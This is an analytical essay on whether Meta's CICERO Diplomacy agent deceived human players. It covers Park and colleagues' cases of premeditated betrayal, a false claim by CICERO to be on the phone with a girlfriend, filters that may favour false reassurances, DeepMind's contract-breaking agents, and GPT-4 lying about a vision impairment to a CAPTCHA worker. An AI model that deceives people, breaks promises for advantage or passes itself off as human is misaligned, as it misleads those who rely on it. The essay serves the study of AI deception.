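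Humans also admitted lying more to CICERO than to each other, marking 273 messages to CICERO and 45 messages to humans as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages humans sent, which exaggerates the contrast because humans wrote to CICERO more often. Humans marked about 5% of their messages to CICERO and about 2% of their messages to each other as lies.

Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes Jonathan May, one of the study's co-authors, as calling what CICERO says over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. The study's own results are better than that suggests, since the detector found few broken promises and about one in nine of CICERO's attempts to persuade a human succeeded. There is more support for May's other conclusion, that CICERO is good mainly because it chooses good moves. It beat people who were better at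 persuasion than it was, and its planner is the obvious explanation.

### The missing tests

Answering Gratch properly would require having CICERO play against people with its messages restricted or removed. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games in which CICERO could send only information about moves. So few games could reveal a collapse in its win rate, but not a moderate decline.

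No one seems to have tested CICERO against people in games with hours or days per turn, so Marcus and Davis's guess that humans would still lead there remains open. Later research has mostly turned to newer language models. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), much of the work on language models in Diplomacy still emphasises how games end and explores the negotiation relatively little.

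## Deception, persuasion and the safety concerns

Even if CICERO won mainly through its moves, Meta had built a program to influence people who did not know they were talking to a program. In the days after the announcement, several commenters on AI safety forums were dismayed more by how Meta presented CICERO than by what it could do. Diplomacy players form alliances to destroy somebody else, and Meta had called this cooperation. One commenter found it depressing that a company would advertise such work with pride. Another had learned little about the technology, but now expected careless developers to easily justify dangerous projects in public.

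Others thought the alarm was misplaced. One commenter compared CICERO to computer opponents in the strategy game Civilization, which sometimes attack after signing a peace treaty. CICERO's skill did not carry over even to other versions of Diplomacy, and a system that could deceive people in ordinary life would need much stronger social reasoning from another source. Another commenter found it mildly encouraging that cooperation paid off even in such a destructive game.

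These replies are less convincing as an answer to concerns about scale. CICERO could already hold conversations with six people at once, and a more capable program with enough computing power could talk to millions.

### Cooperation and its uses

Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how machines can work with people and each other, were more positive. Yoram Bachrach, a DeepMind computer scientist who had also worked on Diplomacy, told USC ICT that the results were "spectacular" and that the game was an exceptional environment for this kind of research.

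Diplomacy suits research on cooperative AI because its players have both shared and conflicting interests. Brown and colleagues cite researchers in the field who point out that most real relationships are like this, so bargaining comes with mistrust, deception and doubts about whether people will keep their commitments. It also means that skill at cooperating isn't always good for everyone else. A program that can predict which offer England will accept may also be able to predict which false promise England will believe. And when two players coordinate well, a third usually loses out, as customers do when firms cooperate to fix prices.

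Two weeks after Meta announced CICERO, Kramár, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published a different approach to honesty. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate through formal contracts instead of English. A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair D = (R_i, R_j), where R_i is the set of orders that player *i* may still give. Under a peace contract, for example, neither player may order a unit into the other's supply centres or a province the other occupies.

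When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break their contracts, and even simple contract-breakers won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word. But when most agents punished anyone who broke a contract, the simple contract-breakers won less often than the honest agents. A contract-breaker that adapted to such opponents did best by breaking its word very rarely. It still kept a slight advantage, and punishing others also hurts the punisher, so the team does not consider the arrangement completely stable.

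In these experiments, agents stay honest because the others penalize dishonesty. Meta instead tried to build honesty into CICERO, and tested it in a league where anonymity limited the consequences of breaking a promise.

### What Meta's researchers claimed

The dispute over CICERO's honesty concerns two statements. Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful", and Mike Lewis said it would "never intentionally backstab", adding that it sometimes changes its mind.

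Unlike "largely," "never" allows no exceptions, but "intentionally" limits Lewis's claim to what CICERO is planning when it speaks. Neither statement means that CICERO keeps its promises.

Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on Meta's team, described honesty as good strategy. In Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, he recalled that as CICERO became more truthful, it became more likely to tell players that it was about to attack them, yet it performed better. Goff plays this way himself, because someone who hears the truth about an attack is more likely to believe a later promise of peace. The warning does the attacker little harm, since the victim can't tell whether it is a bluff. According to Goff, CICERO learned not to volunteer information without a purpose, but it usually gave an honest answer to a direct question.

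Goff gave no figures, and his colleagues thought leaks harmful enough to build a filter against them. He also said only that lying is pointless "most of the time", which allows for an occasional lie that decides a game.

Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, suspected that CICERO had told such lies. He told Courthouse News that the sentence about honesty had struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". Players gain an advantage by betraying allies at key moments, so he doubted that a program could finish in the top 10% without doing so. He and four other researchers went through the game data that Meta had released.

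### The case against CICERO

Park, Goldstein and colleagues concluded in *AI Deception* (2023) that CICERO was "an expert liar". The journal *Patterns* published a version of their survey in May 2024. They define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An AI can meet this definition without beliefs or goals of its own if it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human and that some other aim, such as winning, explains well.

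Park and colleagues consider a commitment honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. They give examples of CICERO failing each condition.

The best-known example comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France and people played England and Germany. CICERO and Germany discussed attacking the North Sea, and CICERO asked which of them should move in. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and England believed it. CICERO then told Germany to go ahead and remarked that England thought France was on England's side. CICERO finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

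Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it made the promise to England.

They also describe betrayals that CICERO need not have planned in advance. In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, CICERO played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.

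CICERO also told a lie unrelated to its moves. When it returned after a ten-minute infrastructure failure, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making the player trust it as a fellow human.

### A plot, a change of plan or a mistake

Park and colleagues define deception in a way that does not require intentions, but they also accuse CICERO of premeditation, which does require them. Such a charge would be hard to interpret for most AI systems, but CICERO always has an explicit plan for the current turn. Whether its promise to England was sincere therefore depends on which orders it was planning when it sent the message.

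CICERO may have been planning to help England. It replans after every message it sends or receives, so it could have planned an attack while talking to Germany, switched to defending the North Sea while talking to England, and switched back a minute later. The order of the messages doesn't rule this out. Two such changes would be a suspicious coincidence in a person, but they are less surprising in CICERO because its forecasts shift with each conversation and can easily change which of two similarly valued plans it prefers.

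Or CICERO may have been planning the attack all along and sent a message that contradicted its plan. Bakhtin and colleagues admit that this sometimes happened, and their test of the contradiction filter allows a rough estimate of how often. Seven of the roughly 770 test messages that the filter let through, or 0.9%, were contradictions. If the league messages were similar, about 48 of the 5,277 that CICERO sent contradicted its plan at the time, or slightly more than one per game. The true number may be higher, because the team tuned the filter on the same sample.

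So even if nothing in the system favours deception, anyone who reads all forty games should expect to find dozens of these contradictions, a few of which will probably look planned.

But CICERO's design may favour some of these mistakes. Suppose it is planning to attack England, and the dialogue model writes both an honest warning and a false reassurance. The filter for contradictions should block the reassurance, but it sometimes misses false messages. A second filter, which protects CICERO's interests, is then more likely to discard the warning than the reassurance, because the warning would help England defend itself. CICERO would send a lie partly because of its effect on England, although no part of the system had identified it as a lie. This is the most plausible way for CICERO to deceive someone strategically, but it can't have been very common, since the second filter had no effect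 most of the time.

It's also possible that the promise wasn't part of a plan. If CICERO was offering to defend England on later turns, which its planner did not cover, the dialogue model was mostly imitating what people say to their neighbours. It could also have been imitating people when it told Germany what England believed, since human players write such things when they conspire.

Transcripts can't settle whether CICERO intended to deceive, because they show what it said and did but not what it was planning in between. Researchers who study human lies have the same difficulty. *It Takes Two to Lie* addressed it by having Diplomacy players mark their own messages as true or false as they played, which recorded what they meant at the time.

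A log of CICERO's intents would also show whether the promise was false when CICERO sent it. If the intent behind the promise included defending England, CICERO changed its plan later. If it included the attack, the promise was already false, and the scores of the rejected messages would show whether the filters had ranked it above a more truthful one.

England would have been in trouble whether CICERO had lied or later changed its plan. One later commentator considered it absurd to excuse CICERO because each message might have matched a plan that lasted only until the next one. That seems right as a judgment of whether people could rely on CICERO. It dropped its promises when it found a better move, so people who believed them would regularly have expected too much. By Park and colleagues' definition, this may count as deception even if CICERO planned to keep every promise when it made it.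 The transcripts are good evidence that CICERO was unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it intended to break its promises when it made them.

CICERO's main safeguards for honesty compared its messages with its orders, so they couldn't check the story about the girlfriend, which didn't involve a plan. The dialogue model probably wrote what a person might say after disappearing for ten minutes. The excuse shows how little of what CICERO said those safeguards covered, although one excuse is not a systematic pattern.

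### Examples, rates and Meta's reply

Park and colleagues chose their examples from thousands of messages and did not estimate how often CICERO deceived people. In the 2024 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, CICERO broke commitments about half as often per message as humans did, though the detector made many errors. Jonathan May, who co-wrote that study, told Lee that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

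These findings fit "largely honest" better than "expert liar". But a low rate of lying doesn't show that the lies were harmless. A player who breaks one promise when an ally has left a border open may gain more than one who lies constantly and is never believed. CICERO probably broke its promises mostly on turns when it had a lot to gain, because past conversations had so little influence on the final move its planner chose, but it would be useful to confirm this.

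Park and colleagues also accused Meta of convincing the journal Science to publish a "falsehood" about CICERO's honesty. This goes too far, because Bakhtin and colleagues disclosed the contradictory messages and the filter's misses in that article. A fairer criticism is that they called CICERO largely honest based on its design and its results in tests of individual messages, but did not report in the article how often it kept its promises in the league.

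Meta did not contest the findings about deception when Agence France-Presse asked about them in May 2024, according to Taipei Times (2024). It said that CICERO was "purely a research project", that its researchers had trained the models only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research or its lessons in products. This response addresses the worry that CICERO is dangerous but does not address the charge that Meta misdescribed it. It also fits poorly with Meta's 2022 publicity, which promoted the technology as a step towards assistants and negotiating agents.

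The commentator who rejected Meta's excuse also thought Park and colleagues were too strict. People sometimes have good reasons to go back on an agreement, and they don't deceive anyone if they give fair warning, but CICERO gave no warning. Still, lying in a game that rewards lies is fairly harmless, and the commentator worried that treating all deception as equally terrible encourages developers to hide it behind phrases like "changes its mind". This seems the most sensible position. Meta could have said that CICERO broke promises when it was to its advantage, as human players do, and few people would have been shocked.

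### Disclosure and misuse

Unlike lying about moves, pretending to be human is not part of Diplomacy. Meta did not tell players which games included CICERO, relying instead on webDiplomacy's general notice to users that the site took part in AI research. Brown and colleagues worried that players would single CICERO out and make the test unfair, and they also wanted to see whether it could pass as a person. After the experiment, they told all the participants about CICERO, asked players for permission to publish their conversations and gave them a way to contact the team.

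The 2024 games suggest that the concern about fairness was justified, since people who knew bots were present lied more to CICERO than to each other. But a result that depends on secrecy is weak evidence of how persuasive an AI negotiator would be if people knew it was an AI. Jonathan Gratch, a negotiation researcher, told USC ICT that manipulation is "not necessarily bad" and could, for instance, help people make healthier choices. He wanted guardrails, including telling people that they are talking to an AI and that it will not lie to them.

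Park and colleagues propose "bot-or-not" laws, under which companies would have to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, and AI-generated material would carry a clear mark, such as a thick red border. Brown and colleagues at Meta also mention required disclosure of bots in commercial and political settings as one possible safeguard against misuse. They say the method behind CICERO could help someone teach a skill or defraud a person, and they call for more research on safeguards before anyone deploys it.

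The two teams disagree more about whether Meta should have built CICERO. Park and colleagues think an ethics board might have steered Meta towards a collaborative game. They would also treat any AI capable of deception as high-risk by default under the European Union's AI Act, which would require testing, record-keeping and human oversight. They reject an exemption for game-playing programs because the research can feed into other products. In *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, members of the team write that seeing such programs as benign is short-sighted.

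A purely collaborative game would have been safer, but it would have left out the conflicts of interest that make negotiation difficult. A fraudster would have little use for the parts of CICERO that were specific to Diplomacy, but could use the more general idea of letting a planner decide what a language model should try to get someone to do. Park and colleagues are therefore right that a game can be a place to develop risky techniques, though this doesn't justify regulating every program that bluffs at poker as though it were dangerous.

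Language models soon proved able to deceive without CICERO's architecture. Park and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. GPT-4 asked a freelance worker for help, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Nobody had suggested that it lie. By November 2025, another survey, *AI Deception* (2025), described deception as a demonstrated risk in both language models and AI agents. The forum commenters who had expected dangerous deception to come from more general systems were right about the source, but their prediction was never very reassuring.
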